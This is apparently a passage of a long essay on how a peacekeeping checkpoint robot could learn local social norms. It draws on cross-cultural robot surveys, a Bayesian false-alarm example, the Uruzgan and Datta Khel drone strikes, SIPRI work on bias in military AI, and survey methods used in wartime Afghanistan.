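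In the second experiment, 25.1 per cent of the Americans and 18.7 per cent of the Japanese who read about the robot refused to blame it at all, saying, for instance, that it was just a machine or that its programmers were responsible. Komatsu and colleagues excluded these people when comparing the robot with the human, so the results describe only those who were willing to judge it. At a checkpoint, the others would presumably be angry with the soldiers, the mission or the country that sent them. That may be the more accurate judgement, since the law also places responsibility there.

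### Household robots in China and the United States

Li, Milani and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures*, surveyed 301 American and 435 Chinese participants about household robots. Participants read about situations in which two or three norms conflicted, and rated their agreement with each possible robot action from 1 to 7.

The largest difference concerned a dinner party at which the robot overhears that a guest may be allergic to the food. Both groups preferred that the robot tell only the host. But Chinese participants gave an average rating of 4.21 to the robot doing nothing, out of respect for table manners, while American participants gave this 1.66. Li and colleagues point out that food allergies are less common in Asia and that people there take them less seriously. The two groups may therefore have agreed that safety comes before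 manners but disagreed about whether the guest was in danger. If so, a robot would be wrong to conclude from these ratings that Chinese users put manners before safety.

In an emergency, such as a fire while the owner was in the bathroom, American participants preferred the robot to burst in (5.35, against 4.32 for knocking first), while Chinese participants slightly preferred it to knock (4.79 against 4.56). Both groups favored bursting in more for a fire than for a broken pipe. When someone was walking on the wrong side of a corridor, both groups wanted the robot to give way, but Chinese participants were more sympathetic to a robot that kept to the rule.

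For Chinese participants, the right behavior also depended on whom the robot was talking to. When it had to comment on someone's clothes, they wanted it to be tactful with its owner and the owner's friends, and more honest with strangers. American participants wanted it to be honest with everyone. So even a fairly precise local norm, such as "be tactful about appearance", could be wrong for some of the people the robot meets.

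In the survey by Li and colleagues, the Chinese participants were on average ten years younger than the Americans and more of them were women, so some of the differences may come from age or sex. Li and colleagues asked only about robots, so they, like Bliss, cannot say whether people would have wanted something else from a human. The robots in the survey also had owners, and when an investigator wanted evidence about an accident, participants preferred the robot to follow its owner's orders (5.40) over always telling the truth (4.71). The checkpoint robot's owner is the mission, and the people being searched have no reason to want the robot to put the mission's orders ahead of the truth.

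### Judged alike or judged differently

Inbar and Meyer found that people judged robot and human guards alike, but Komatsu and colleagues found that people blamed robots more. The results differ partly because the teams asked different questions. Inbar and Meyer asked for impressions of a guard's manners in a routine encounter, while Komatsu and colleagues asked about a decision that led to deaths. Even then, the Americans held the robot and the repairman to the same norm, though they differed in how much they excused each for failing to act.

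The size of the experiments may explain some of the rest. Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. If half of the 101 people in Inbar and Meyer's third experiment saw each kind of guard, the experiment had less than an even chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Komatsu and colleagues found for inaction. The fourth experiment was twice as big and would probably have detected it. A large difference in how people judge the manners of robots and humans is therefore unlikely, at least among Americans online, but a small one is quite possible.

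The questions could also have hidden a difference, because a scale from 1 to 5 gave participants no way to say that a machine cannot be fair or unfair. In the mining experiment, between a fifth and a quarter of participants held a similar view about blame, which the researchers learned only by asking them to explain their answers in their own words.

A more basic problem is that all these comparisons use situations a human could be in, so they cannot reveal norms that people hold only for machines. People could want the same "Hello" from a robot and a human and still demand that the robot delete its recordings of searches. Li and colleagues found a hint of such norms when people in both countries preferred a household robot to ask for payment details it needed, even though it could have found them in the owner's purchase history. Nobody has tested whether a community that wants women to search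 women would count a robot's arm as male, female or neither.

On this evidence, a mission could reasonably begin by giving the robot the manners that local people expect of a human guard, and ask them separately about recording, searching and stepping into fights. Giving it those manners would be a guess in nearly all the countries where peacekeepers work, because nobody has tested the idea there. There has been some research with Arabic speakers. Komatsu and colleagues cite a 2015 comparison by Andrist and colleagues of how credible English and Arabic speakers find a robot's speech, and Li and colleagues cite Salem, Ziadee and Sakr (2014) on how culture affects people's opinions of a polite robot. Neither study was about a robot with the power to stop anyone. Li and colleagues planned to extend their survey to the Middle East. There appear to be no comparable experiments with African participants,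 although several of the largest missions have been in Africa.

Recent work has not filled the gap. *Testing Implicit Attitudes Toward Prospective Military Reconnaissance Robots* (2025) is about soldiers' attitudes to robots on their own side, but it makes the useful criticism that most research on whether people accept military robots relies only on what they say about them. The researchers adapted an implicit association test, which infers attitudes from how quickly people sort words and pictures, to detect views that soldiers might not report. Civilians at a checkpoint have more reason than soldiers to hide their opinions, and a herder who is asked by a man in uniform whether he minds the robot will probably say that it is fine.

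## How a machine misreads people when it uses the wrong norms

A robot also uses social norms to interpret people's behavior, and misreading people can do far more harm than being rude to them. A robot with perfect manners can still report a harmless person as a threat because it interprets behavior by the wrong norms, as with the herder who walked right up to the checkpoint robot.

### The same rifle in two places

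Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how this can happen. All the numbers in the example are invented. Suppose that one person in 1,000 on a road is hostile, meaning that they intend to attack, and that 90 per cent of hostile people carry a rifle. If *H* stands for "this person is hostile" and *R* for "this person carries a rifle", the rule is:

P(*H* given *R*) = P(*R* given *H*) × P(*H*) ÷ [P(*R* given *H*) × P(*H*) + P(*R* given not *H*) × P(not *H*)]

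A robot that uses its designers' norms abroad can overestimate how likely an armed person is to be hostile. If one person in 1,000 is hostile, and 90 per cent of hostile people but only 2 per cent of harmless people carry a rifle in the designers' country, the chance that somebody with a rifle is hostile is 0.9 × 0.001 ÷ (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999), or about 4.3 per cent. If 60 per cent of harmless people carry one in the country where the robot works, perhaps to protect their animals, the chance there is only 0.15 per cent.

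| Out of 100,000 people | Designers' country | Host country |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile people with a rifle | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless people with a rifle | 1,998 | 59,940 |
| Chance that a person with a rifle is hostile | 4.3% | 0.15% |

Suppose the robot raises an alarm whenever it estimates that a person's chance of being hostile exceeds 1 per cent. At home, about one alarm in 23 is correct, which guards might accept if they respond only by asking the person a question. Abroad, the robot still assumes that 2 per cent of harmless people are armed, so it estimates a 4.3 per cent chance of hostility for everyone with a rifle. It raises an alarm for about 60 per cent of the people on the road, and only one alarm in 667 is correct. The camera has recognised every rifle, so an engineer testing the sensor would find no fault.

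A rifle is much weaker evidence of hostility abroad than at home. At home, rifles are 45 times as common among hostile people as among harmless ones, but abroad they are only 1.5 times as common. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio. When it is close to 1, the sign barely helps the robot distinguish hostile people from harmless ones, however alarming it looks to a foreigner.

The error grows quickly when a system combines several signs. Suppose three signs are each ten times as common among hostile people as among harmless people in the designers' country. Together they multiply the odds that someone is hostile by 1,000, which raises the chance from one in 1,000 to about one in two. If harmless people in the host country show all three signs as often as hostile people do, the true chance is still one in 1,000. This calculation also assumes that the signs are independent, which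 they are not when one innocent cause produces all of them.

### The convoy in Uruzgan

People also make this mistake without autonomous machines. On 21 February 2010, American helicopters fired on three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, whose occupants all turned out to be civilians. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) contains the official record of what the crews said, which the *Los Angeles Times* obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

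A team of American special forces, with Afghan soldiers and police, was searching the village of Khod. Intercepted radio messages suggested that the Taliban were gathering to attack them. The team could not see the vehicles, so its commander relied on a Predator drone crew in Nevada. Analysts in Florida, called screeners, watched the same video and sent the crew written messages. The crew decided what to pass on by radio.

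Soon after six in the morning the vehicles stopped and the passengers got out to pray. "Praying? I mean seriously, that's what they do," said one of the crew, according to Holder's *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (2021). Another predicted that they would do something "nefarious". Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a reconstruction based on the investigation's files, points out that this was the ordinary dawn prayer with which any devout Muslim starts the day. Taliban fighters pray at dawn, but so do a great many other Afghans, so the prayer must have been almost no evidence that the passengers were Taliban.

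The crew at first called the passengers "individuals" and "guys". After they thought they saw a rifle, they switched to "MAMs", short for military-age males. The term makes men partly suspect because of their age and sex, and the age range was loosely defined. The air controller beside the ground commander later told investigators that a military-age male could be as young as 13.

When the screeners reported a child, the drone's camera operator doubted that Afghans would have children out at that hour. The pilot told the ground team there were two "possible" children, and the crew later described them as adolescents. The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*, a reprint of Cloud's account for the *Los Angeles Times*, says as many as four passengers were under six. The families had agreed to set out before dawn because they had a long drive to the main road.

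The crew also treated a lack of visible weapons as evidence of hostility. They could see few weapons, and the pilot suggested that the men were hiding them under their loose clothes. By Bayes' rule, if seeing a rifle makes hostility more likely, then looking for one and not finding it must make hostility less likely, even if only slightly. The crew and the controller made a similar mistake about the route. They thought the vehicles were coming to attack while they drove towards Khod, and going round to attack from the side when they turned away. When an investigator asked the controller whether the travellers could have done anything to prevent the strike, he replied that they could have "travelled north".

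Driving in a group in the dark also looked suspicious. Holder explains that the passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban have persecuted, and were crossing Taliban territory. They travelled together and at night to be safer, so several of the signs that made them look like Taliban came from their fear of the Taliban.

Not everybody misread the convoy. The screeners thought it was leaving the area, but the crew did not pass this on. Captain Brad Cowan, a military lawyer in Kandahar, saw no hostile act or intent in the video. He did not count ordinary rifles as a sign of hostility because, as he told investigators, "Everybody has a weapon in this country." In effect, he was correcting the number that is wrong in the invented example. According to Geographical Imaginations, Cowan recommended a show of force, and his headquarters began arranging for other helicopters to stop and search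 the vehicles. The ground commander did not know this when he ordered the strike. Searchers later found no weapons.

The number of dead is still disputed. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) gives up to 23 killed and 12 injured. Holder reports that the military's own investigators identified only 15 or 16 dead, while elders from the victims' villages identified 23, including two boys aged three and four.

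Major General Timothy McHale, who led the official investigation, found that the drone crew had ignored or played down information suggesting the convoy was not an attacking force. He called their reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional", according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). He also blamed the command posts for failing to analyse what the crew sent them. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more, but nobody faced a court martial.

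McHale found no breach of the laws of war or the rules of engagement. Holder argues from this that complying with the law is not enough to protect civilians. In his reading, the crew were busy gathering the evidence the rules required for a lawful strike (weapons, adult men, a threatening manoeuvre) and never seriously asked whether the passengers were insurgents. A rule that requires "hostile intent" gives little protection to people whose ordinary behaviour looks hostile to whoever applies it.

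Wrong norms were probably only one of several causes. The intercepted messages were real, the pictures were blurred, and the officer on night duty at the command post had little experience. The error also did not come only from foreigners. Afghan members of the ground force had told the Americans that nobody drove down from there at night with lights on, though being Afghan did not make them experts on how Hazara families travel. But the radio messages could not show who was in these three vehicles, so the crew relied on the prayer, the clothes and the number of men to judge who they were.

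### The council at Datta Khel

On 17 March 2011, missiles from an American drone struck a meeting at Datta Khel, in Pakistan's North Waziristan tribal area. The meeting was a *jirga*, a traditional gathering that settles disputes. Forensic Architecture's *Drone Strikes on a Jirga in Datta Khel* (2013), an investigation that contributed to a UN report, found that the men had met to discuss payment for mining rights at a chromite mine. They were sitting on the ground in two circles. The Pakistani army had authorised the meeting ten days earlier, and members of the local tribal police were there.

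Airwars, an organisation that records civilian deaths from air strikes, attributes the attack to the CIA. It quotes an American official as saying that the dead were heavily armed men, some with clear links to al-Qaeda, and that all of them had "acted in a manner consistent with" militants linked to the group. The official did not describe this behaviour. A large group of men, some of them armed, sitting and talking for hours is as consistent with a jirga as with a meeting of militants. The guns also had an innocent explanation, since the government armed the tribal police.

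Accounts of the dead differ widely:

| Who gave the account | Deaths | Who the dead were |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic Architecture | At least 43 | Civilians |
| Internal record of the local Pakistani authority | 41 | Feared to be all local tribesmen |
| Associated Press, from field research in 2012 | 42 coffins, according to a local farmer | Only four of those at the meeting appeared to be Taliban |
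| Taliban sources, soon after the strike | 26 | 12 Taliban |
| US officials | About half the villagers' figure | No civilians |

Airwars, which collected most of these figures, puts the total at up to 50. Early press reports said that a Taliban commander had died. Long War Journal's *US Predators strike again in al Qaeda stronghold of Datta Khel* (2011) names him as Sharabat Khan and adds that several foreign fighters reportedly died with him. But Democracy Now!'s *Up to 40 Pakistani Civilians Killed in U.S. Drone Strike* (2011) reports that the head of the Pakistani army said the victims were peaceful citizens, including elders.

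The meeting would not be a Taliban meeting just because some Taliban attended. Brigadier Abdullah Dogar, who commanded Pakistani forces in the area, accepted that one or two might have been there, because the Taliban sent people to such councils. A system that classifies a whole gathering by its most suspicious member would classify almost any council as hostile in a district where an armed group has influence.

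Datta Khel is weaker evidence of misreading than Uruzgan, because no transcript shows what the Americans thought they were looking at. They may have known that a particular commander was there and accepted the other deaths. Airwars mentions a report that the strike was revenge for Pakistan's imprisonment of a CIA contractor, whom it had just released. Forensic Architecture adds that the drones must have seen the jirga on its first day, which makes it hard to explain the attack as a hasty reaction to an unfamiliar sight. The case does show that the official defence relied on the men's behaviour, which was normal for the place.

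### How automated systems could repeat the error

People chose the targets in both strikes, but an autonomous weapon would make part of that choice itself. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains that such a weapon, once switched on, fires when its sensors detect something that matches a "generalized target profile". For a type of military vehicle, the profile might combine shape, heat signature, speed and direction. The user does not choose the particular target or the exact time and place of the strike, and so has to judge in advance everything that might match the profile.

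A profile can work tolerably well for a warship, which looks like a warship in any country. The ICRC says that armed forces mostly use these weapons against targets such as missiles, radars and ships, usually where there are no civilians and with a person supervising. It worries much more about objects that are military only because of how someone is using them. A weapon set to attack ordinary trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over might also attack similar trucks full of fleeing families. A profile of three vehicles driving together before dawn would have matched the civilian convoy at Uruzgan.

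People are even harder to describe in a profile. A soldier who puts down a rifle and raises his hands may produce nearly the same sensor readings as one who is about to lift a rifle and fire. States disagree even about the white flag, which some regard as surrender and others only as a request to talk. In the 2026 edition of the paper, the ICRC repeats its call for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people and limit the rest to targets that are military by nature.

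The checkpoint robot is unarmed, but it may use the same kind of profile to decide whom to report. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 2025 report, *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, covers both autonomous weapons and systems that only advise. It defines bias as a system's unintended, systemic and unfair inclination for or against certain people. A threshold that works for the designers' neighbours but fails for herders would fit this definition, even if the designers had no dislike of herders.

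According to SIPRI, much of the danger comes from proxies. No sensor can measure hostility, so developers choose something measurable to stand in for it. Where fighters wear no uniform, the proxy may be a group of young men with guns, who could be hunting or firing into the air at a celebration. Bruun and Bo (2025) add the example of prepaid phone cards in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, a summary of their SIPRI report. Developers might treat these cards as a sign of the enemy without knowing that migrant workers use them too. A system that looks for temporary command centres could mistake a religious gathering for enemy activity, which comes close to what may have happened at Datta Khel.

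A proxy can also cause a machine to overlook people who need protection. In one of SIPRI's hypothetical cases, a weapon does not fire when it detects arms raised above the head. Experts at SIPRI's workshop objected that people surrender differently across cultures, so the weapon might attack someone whose gesture it does not recognize.

SIPRI based the report on existing literature, five interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed invented cases, so it shows how these errors could arise but not how often they do. The experts disagreed about the law. Some doubted that very general profiles could satisfy the duty to judge each target in its context, while others thought the law gives armed forces wide discretion in choosing a profile. SIPRI concludes that even on the more permissive view, a criterion may be unlawful if it is unreasonable and produces foreseeable, systematic errors.

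An advisory system does harm only if someone acts on its advice. This gives some protection at the checkpoint, where a soldier can look at the herder before acting. But the soldier may have only seconds, and SIPRI warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Systems that learn from their users could make this worse. If the Predator crew had been correcting such a system, it might have learned from their irritation at reports of children to report fewer children.

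### What retuning would need

Defenders of these machines can reply that a machine is easier to correct than a soldier and does not panic. The first point is strong. After Uruzgan, McHale recommended that the military stop using the term "MAM" because it implied that all adult males were combatants, and McChrystal agreed. But three years later, according to Geographical Imaginations, the journalist Nick Turse found that both the term and the attitude had survived. An engineer, by contrast, could change 2 per cent to 60 per cent in every robot overnight.

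The second half is less convincing, because panic was not the main problem at Uruzgan. The drone crew watched the convoy for more than three hours, and McHale praised the ground commander for his patience. But the crew did want a strike. They admired the vehicles as a target and resented the screeners' reports of children. A machine would not have wanted a strike, and it might well have passed on the word "child" without adding "possible". With the wrong numbers, though, it would still have counted the prayer, the darkness and the men as three separate reasons for suspicion.

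In *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI* (2025), Ray Acheson, who directs the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will, raises the further objection that AI amplifies human bias as well as copying it. The crew misread one convoy, but the same faulty software in every drone could misread every family that sets out before dawn. A correction would spread just as widely, but someone would have to notice the fault and have the data to correct it.

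The wrong number in the rifle example, the share of harmless people who carry rifles, is the easiest to find. Since 999 people in 1,000 are harmless, a mission can estimate it by counting how many people carry rifles, without knowing who is hostile. A random sample of 1,000 people would usually come within about three percentage points of the true figure. The mission would need separate counts for each group, season and time of day rather than one average for the whole district, because rifle carrying may differ between herders and traders, or between a wedding day and an ordinary market day. It would also need to record which signs occur together, and why.

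Learning how hostile people behave is much harder. If one person in 1,000 is hostile, a mission would have to observe about 100,000 people to include 100 hostile ones. If 500 people pass on each weekly market day, that would take nearly four years, and many people would be counted more than once. By then the attackers would probably have changed their methods. Ordinary behaviour changes as well, for example when fighting drives people onto different roads. SIPRI calls the resulting mismatch between old training data and new conditions "data drift".

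Somebody must also label the examples, and this could go badly wrong in a case like Datta Khel. A system trained on the American account would learn that the whole jirga was hostile, while one trained on the Pakistani authority's record would learn that it was peaceful. A force that counts the men it kills as enemies until someone proves otherwise will produce data that confirm its suspicions. Labels should therefore come from investigations that include local witnesses, and disputed cases should stay marked as disputed.

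Bruun and Bo point out that collecting more representative data may mean more surveillance of local people and less privacy for them. At the checkpoint, the mission would have to watch the herders more closely to teach the robot to leave them alone. A mission can reduce this intrusion by storing counts instead of faces and deleting the recordings. But it can't learn from counts alone why people behave as they do, so it also has to ask them.

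Even perfect retuning cannot make a weak sign informative. With the right numbers, the robot stops raising an alarm at every rifle, but it also misses the 90 armed attackers in every 100,000 people. The mission has to find better signs or protect itself in other ways, such as a barrier that keeps vehicles at a distance. How many harmless people the mission may stop to catch one attacker is a moral question that data cannot settle.

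The answer should depend on what happens after an alarm, since a needless question does less harm than a mistaken missile strike. Cowan's advice to use a show of force at Uruzgan followed this reasoning, because it would have left time to find out who the passengers were. The checkpoint robot could also give soldiers time to find out more. Instead of reporting a "possible threat", it could report that a man is carrying a long stick, as most herders do in the dry season, and that he has not answered yet. If a language model writes the report, someone should check that it does not add its own mistaken assumptions about local norms.

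## What local surveys can and cannot tell a robot

A mission can count rifles to learn how many harmless people carry them, but only those people can say what they expect a robot to do when it meets them on the road. Somebody has to ask them and then turn their answers into instructions the robot can follow.

### From an answer to an action

In 2020, Malle and colleagues described how this could work. Researchers first identify the norms of the community where the robot will work. Engineers build those norms into the software that plans the robot's actions, and members of the community then correct what the software proposes. The cycle repeats until the robot is reliable enough to deploy, and the corrections continue after deployment.

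The first stage builds on the team's studies of norms in everyday scenes. In one experiment, 80 people recruited online looked at pictures of these scenes and had up to 60 seconds per picture to type their answers. In half of the experiment they typed what one is "supposed to do here", and in the other half what one is "not allowed to do here". In a second experiment, 100 people saw a scene and 14 actions, and said whether each action was a norm there. Half of the actions came from the most common answers for that scene and half from other scenes.

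When people had to think of norms themselves, even the most common "supposed to" answer occurred to only 77 per cent of them on average, but more than 90 per cent recognised such norms when they saw them. Open questions alone would make many firm norms look weak. A mission should start with open questions, to discover norms that no foreigner would have thought of, and then read the resulting list to a larger group to see how many agree.

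Prohibitions were harder to collect. People thought of fewer of them, agreed on them less and took longer to recognise them. This matters a lot at the checkpoint, where the robot's worst mistakes would probably be breaking prohibitions. A farmer asked how a robot should behave at his gate may describe the greeting but forget to say that it must not look over the wall, because no neighbour has been tall enough to do so. Interviewers would have to ask about each possible offence separately.

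The next step is to write the answers in a form that software can use. Malle and colleagues write each norm as

*N* = ⟨*S*, *C*, *A*, *D*<sub>f</sub>, *P*⟩

which puts the community *S* and the prevalence *P* alongside the familiar context *C* and action *A*. The strength of the demand, *D*<sub>f</sub>, now runs from −1 (forbidden) to +1 (required). The farmers' greeting rule might become ⟨farming families, an older person leads the party, greet that person first, +0.7, 0.9⟩, with invented numbers. When the robot recognises a context, it loads only the norms for that context.

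Ordinary planning software looks for the most efficient way to reach a goal. Malle and colleagues would treat efficiency as one more norm, with a mild force of perhaps 0.3, so a norm of greeting people, with a force of 0.7, would outweigh saving ten seconds. The robot is penalized for each norm it breaks but not rewarded for the ones it keeps. Otherwise it could collect endless rewards for things it isn't doing, such as crashing into people.

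The software is tested through a game. A person from the community tells the software where it is and what its task is, the software proposes a series of actions, and the person says what is wrong with them. The mistake may be a misread situation, a missing norm, or a norm given too much or too little weight, and each needs a different correction. The game begins as text and can later move into virtual reality. In the game, a robot can propose opening a woman's bag in front of men without humiliating anybody. This is useful because a robot that only watches a well-behaved community will rarely see anyone break a prohibition.

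Malle and colleagues say that the method has not yet been fully tested. Their main example is a nurse's assistant in a hospital, where engineers can also consult manuals and training materials. No such manual exists for the road into the market town. They also chose the pictures themselves. If a mission's engineers did the same, residents would answer only the questions that foreigners had thought to ask.

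Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality for Robotic Norm Violation*, regard the source of a robot's norms as an open question and suggest participatory design as one solution. Researchers would work with particular communities to learn which norms people there follow in which situations. The farmers, the herders, the traders and the younger women could each list awkward situations before anyone wrote a questionnaire. Wen and Williams also worry about "norm policing", where robots that point out bad behaviour become tools of surveillance or state oppression. The survey data carries a similar risk, because a file that lists what women in the town are supposed to do could guide a polite robot but, with a small change to the software, could also be used to list the women who do otherwise.

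### Ninety societies and one town

A mission in a hurry might prefer to use existing survey data. The broadest set comes from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, described in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. Between July 2023 and May 2024, researchers surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies. They combined 15 behaviours, such as arguing, eating, crying and using a mobile phone, with ten situations, such as a funeral, a bus and a job interview, to make 150 scenarios. Each participant rated a random selection of these on a six-point scale from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate.

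The results are mildly encouraging for designers, because norms varied far more between situations than between societies. Norms had also changed little since a smaller survey in 2000–2003, although crying had become more acceptable in all 22 societies compared, and arguing and flirting less acceptable in most. The paper concludes that people who move abroad will probably find that much the same everyday behaviour is acceptable there as at home. A robot that brought ordinary good manners with it might therefore be right most of the time, but people at the checkpoint could still be angry about the norms it got wrong.

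The scenarios have little to do with a checkpoint. None involves a soldier, a search, somebody's house or a machine, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not study hierarchical or intergroup contexts. Some questions were also too sensitive to ask. To satisfy local ethics committees, the researchers left kissing out of the survey in Saudi Arabia, and both kissing and flirting out of the one in Kuwait. Surveys may well omit the behaviors governed by the strongest norms.

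Students made up 70 per cent of the study's sample in the average society, and the average age was 28, according to *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026), which used the study as a benchmark for language models. The samples do not represent whole nations, but in 54 societies the students' average ratings were almost identical to those of the full sample, with a correlation of 0.98.

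Students make up most of the full sample, so that correlation largely compares students with themselves. Representative national surveys provide better evidence. On questions about values, such as belief in God, the societies' averages correlated with those from the national surveys at between 0.73 and 0.85. The data therefore seem good enough to compare countries, for instance to see where people are stricter about swearing in public.

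These surveys are not good enough to guide a robot in one town. A Protestant university in Kinshasa approved the study for the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If its students gave many of the answers, they were some 1,500 kilometres from the eastern provinces where most of the peacekeepers work, and probably few of them had spent their lives herding cattle past armed men. Each society also supplied only about 54 ratings per scenario on average, and only one for some scenarios. Assuming individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average of 54 ratings is uncertain by about 0.4 points either way, even if the sample is perfectly random. A national average also combines communities whose disagreements may be the reason for the peacekeeping mission.

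The study could still help an interviewer decide what to ask first. For example, if opinions about eating in public differ widely between neighbouring countries, it would make sense to ask about that early.

### The courtyard

A mission that runs its own survey can ask about the actual situation but still get a misleading answer. Suppose the robot has to look for unexploded shells in the courtyards of family houses, and interviewers ask residents whether it may enter when no man is at home. In this invented example, 85 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women say yes. Men make up 80 per cent of the sample because they are easier to find, since they sit at the tea stalls and come to the gate when someone knocks.

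| Who answers | Share who say yes |
|---|---|
| Men only | 85% |
| 80% men, 20% women | 76% |
| Half men, half women | 62.5% |
| Women only | 40% |

The mission would report that 76 per cent said yes (0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 40), and a commander who required a two-thirds majority would send the robot in. With equal numbers of men and women in the sample, the figure would be 62.5 per cent and the robot would stay outside. In a sample of 1,000 people that included 200 women, the 120 women who said no would be only 12 per cent of the total and easy to overlook.

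Interviewing more people in the same way does not correct for the women whom the interviewers never reached. It reduces only the margin of error, which covers chance variation in who is sampled. The usual margin around 76 per cent is about 2.6 percentage points with 1,000 respondents and about 0.3 with 100,000. With the larger sample, the mission would be almost certain of a number that still describes no real population.

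Statisticians can correct the proportions by giving each woman's answer more weight, which lowers the figure from 76 per cent to 62.5. This works if the women who took part think like those who did not. They may not, because a woman who is willing to be interviewed by a stranger may also be more relaxed about an unfamiliar robot.

Even the balanced figure is the wrong one to use, because it includes the men who say yes, and they will by definition be somewhere else when the robot comes in. The women at home have to deal with it, and 60 per cent of them do not want it there. In the notation of Malle and colleagues, the mistake is in *S*, because the mission recorded a norm of "the town" when it needed one for women who are at home without a man. It might need to divide the women further. Widows who run their own households face this situation every day, but a random sample of 200 women could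 include only a handful of them, so the mission would have to seek them out.

The wording of the question also matters. "Enter" could mean a quick look for shells or a search of the bedrooms, and people may answer differently if they know that a male soldier is watching the video. A yes-or-no question leaves out the answer many women might prefer, that the robot may come in if it asks them first.

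The rule is also difficult to apply in practice. The robot cannot see from the gate whether a man is at home, and a woman would have good reason to be frightened if a machine belonging to foreign soldiers asked her whether she was alone. The same procedure for every house would be better. The robot calls out, explains what it is looking for, and waits for an adult to invite it in. The 40 per cent of women who do not mind can then say so, and the others do not have to explain themselves.

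### Asking questions in a war

The example so far depends on people saying what they think. In a war, they may be afraid to, and the interviewers may be afraid to visit them.

For *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, Lyall, Imai and Blair (2011) surveyed 2,754 people in 204 Afghan villages, in five provinces at the centre of the Taliban insurgency. An Afghan company hired local interviewers and negotiated access with village elders, militia commanders and Taliban leaders. Even so, local Taliban pulled one clean-shaven interviewer from his car and blackened his face with motor oil to mark him as sinful. A roadside bomb wounded a district manager the day after he sent the last completed questionnaires to Kabul.

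All 2,754 respondents were men. Lyall and colleagues say they made the difficult decision to interview only men because of the cultural and logistical problems of interviewing women in violent and very conservative areas. This did not invalidate their findings about men, but if they had asked the courtyard question, they would have reported 85 per cent.

The interviews were also held in public, as custom required, with an average of three people present besides the interviewer. A young man may give the answer his uncle expects if his uncle is listening. Village leaders can also affect the results by refusing access, which excludes their villages from the survey, and they are unlikely to welcome questions about whether their own authority is popular. To gather reliable guidance for the robot, a mission would need female interviewers for women, a way to talk to people apart from their relatives,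 and more than one way to gain access to each community.

Some interviewers invent interviews. When a village is dangerous, an interviewer can sit by the road and fill in the forms himself, which Afghans call "curb-squatting". Supervisors checked a quarter of the interviews in this survey by watching them or contacting the respondents again. Invented interviews would be especially harmful in a norm survey because they would probably look convincing. An interviewer from the area would write down what everybody supposedly knows about local customs, and the data would be missing the disagreements that the survey was meant to find.

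To protect interviewers and respondents from dangerous answers, Lyall and colleagues used indirect questions. In an *endorsement experiment*, interviewers ask for people's opinion of a proposal and vary who supports it. For a proposal to reform Afghanistan's prisons, some men were randomly chosen to hear only about "a recent proposal", others about one by the Taliban, and others about one by "foreign forces". If men who hear that the Taliban support the proposal like it more than those who hear no name, the difference measures support for the Taliban. No single answer reveals what a man thinks of the Taliban, because each man hears only one version. The method needs policies that both the Taliban and foreign forces have actually endorsed. These are hard to find because the two are enemies, but the researchers found four.

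A *list experiment* conceals each person's answer by asking only for a count. In an invented version for the market town, interviewers read out three things that might annoy people, such as dust from the lorries, the price of grain and barking dogs, and ask how many of them annoy the person, but not which. A second group, chosen at random, hears the same list with the checkpoint robot added. If the first group's average is 1.4 and the second group's is 1.8, the robot annoys about 40 per cent of people. Anyone who answers "four" reveals that the robot annoys them, so the list should include something that hardly anybody minds.

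Blair, Imai and Lyall (2014), in *Comparing and Combining List and Endorsement Experiments*, used both methods in Afghanistan and found that they can give similar results if researchers design them carefully. This makes both more believable, though the two methods could share a bias. Indirect questions also give less precise estimates than direct ones. If the counts in the robot example have a standard deviation of 0.9, a list experiment with 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, compared with about 3 for a direct question. These methods only give results for groups, so the robot cannot use them to find out what the woman in front of it wants.

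The Afghan results also suggest that the answers to a norm survey could depend on who is asking. Men whom the international force had harmed supported it less and the Taliban more, but harm by the Taliban did not make people support the international force. Lyall and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to excuse their own side and blame outsiders. If a UN mission's soldiers shoot someone and the mission asks a week later how its robot should behave, many people will tell the mission to go away, and an engineer might misread their anger as a lasting norm about robots. As in the endorsement experiment, the mission could describe the robot to some people as the mission's and to others only as a machine on the road. The difference between the two groups' answers would show how much of the hostility concerns the mission.

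The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative has also repeatedly polled residents of North Kivu, South Kivu and Ituri, in eastern Congo, about their security and the UN mission there, which shows that large surveys are possible close to active fighting. But knowing whether peacekeepers make people feel safer doesn't establish how a peacekeeper should approach a house. Opinions of a mission can also change much faster than manners. In July 2022, crowds attacked UN bases in Goma and other eastern towns. The local way to greet an elder had presumably not changed since the spring, but a greeting from a UN robot might have been much less welcome.

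### The Human Terrain System

The US Army once tried to collect this kind of knowledge itself. It created the Human Terrain System in 2007, amid fears of defeat in Iraq and Afghanistan, to attach academic social scientists to combat units (Price, 2017, *Human Terrain at the Crossroads*). The first team, made up of five soldiers and civilians, joined a brigade in the Afghan province of Khost that February (Sims, *The Human Terrain System*). The team's job was to study the local population and help the commander use the results in his plans.

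The programme grew quickly. According to *At the Limits of Knowledge* (2017), it had more than 500 staff at its peak in 2010, a budget that rose to over $150 million a year, and more than 30 teams in the two countries. Some officers complained that it undermined the armed forces' efforts to develop their own cultural skills. It ended in 2014. CounterPunch's *The Rise and Fall of the Human Terrain System* (2015) gives the total cost as more than $725 million.

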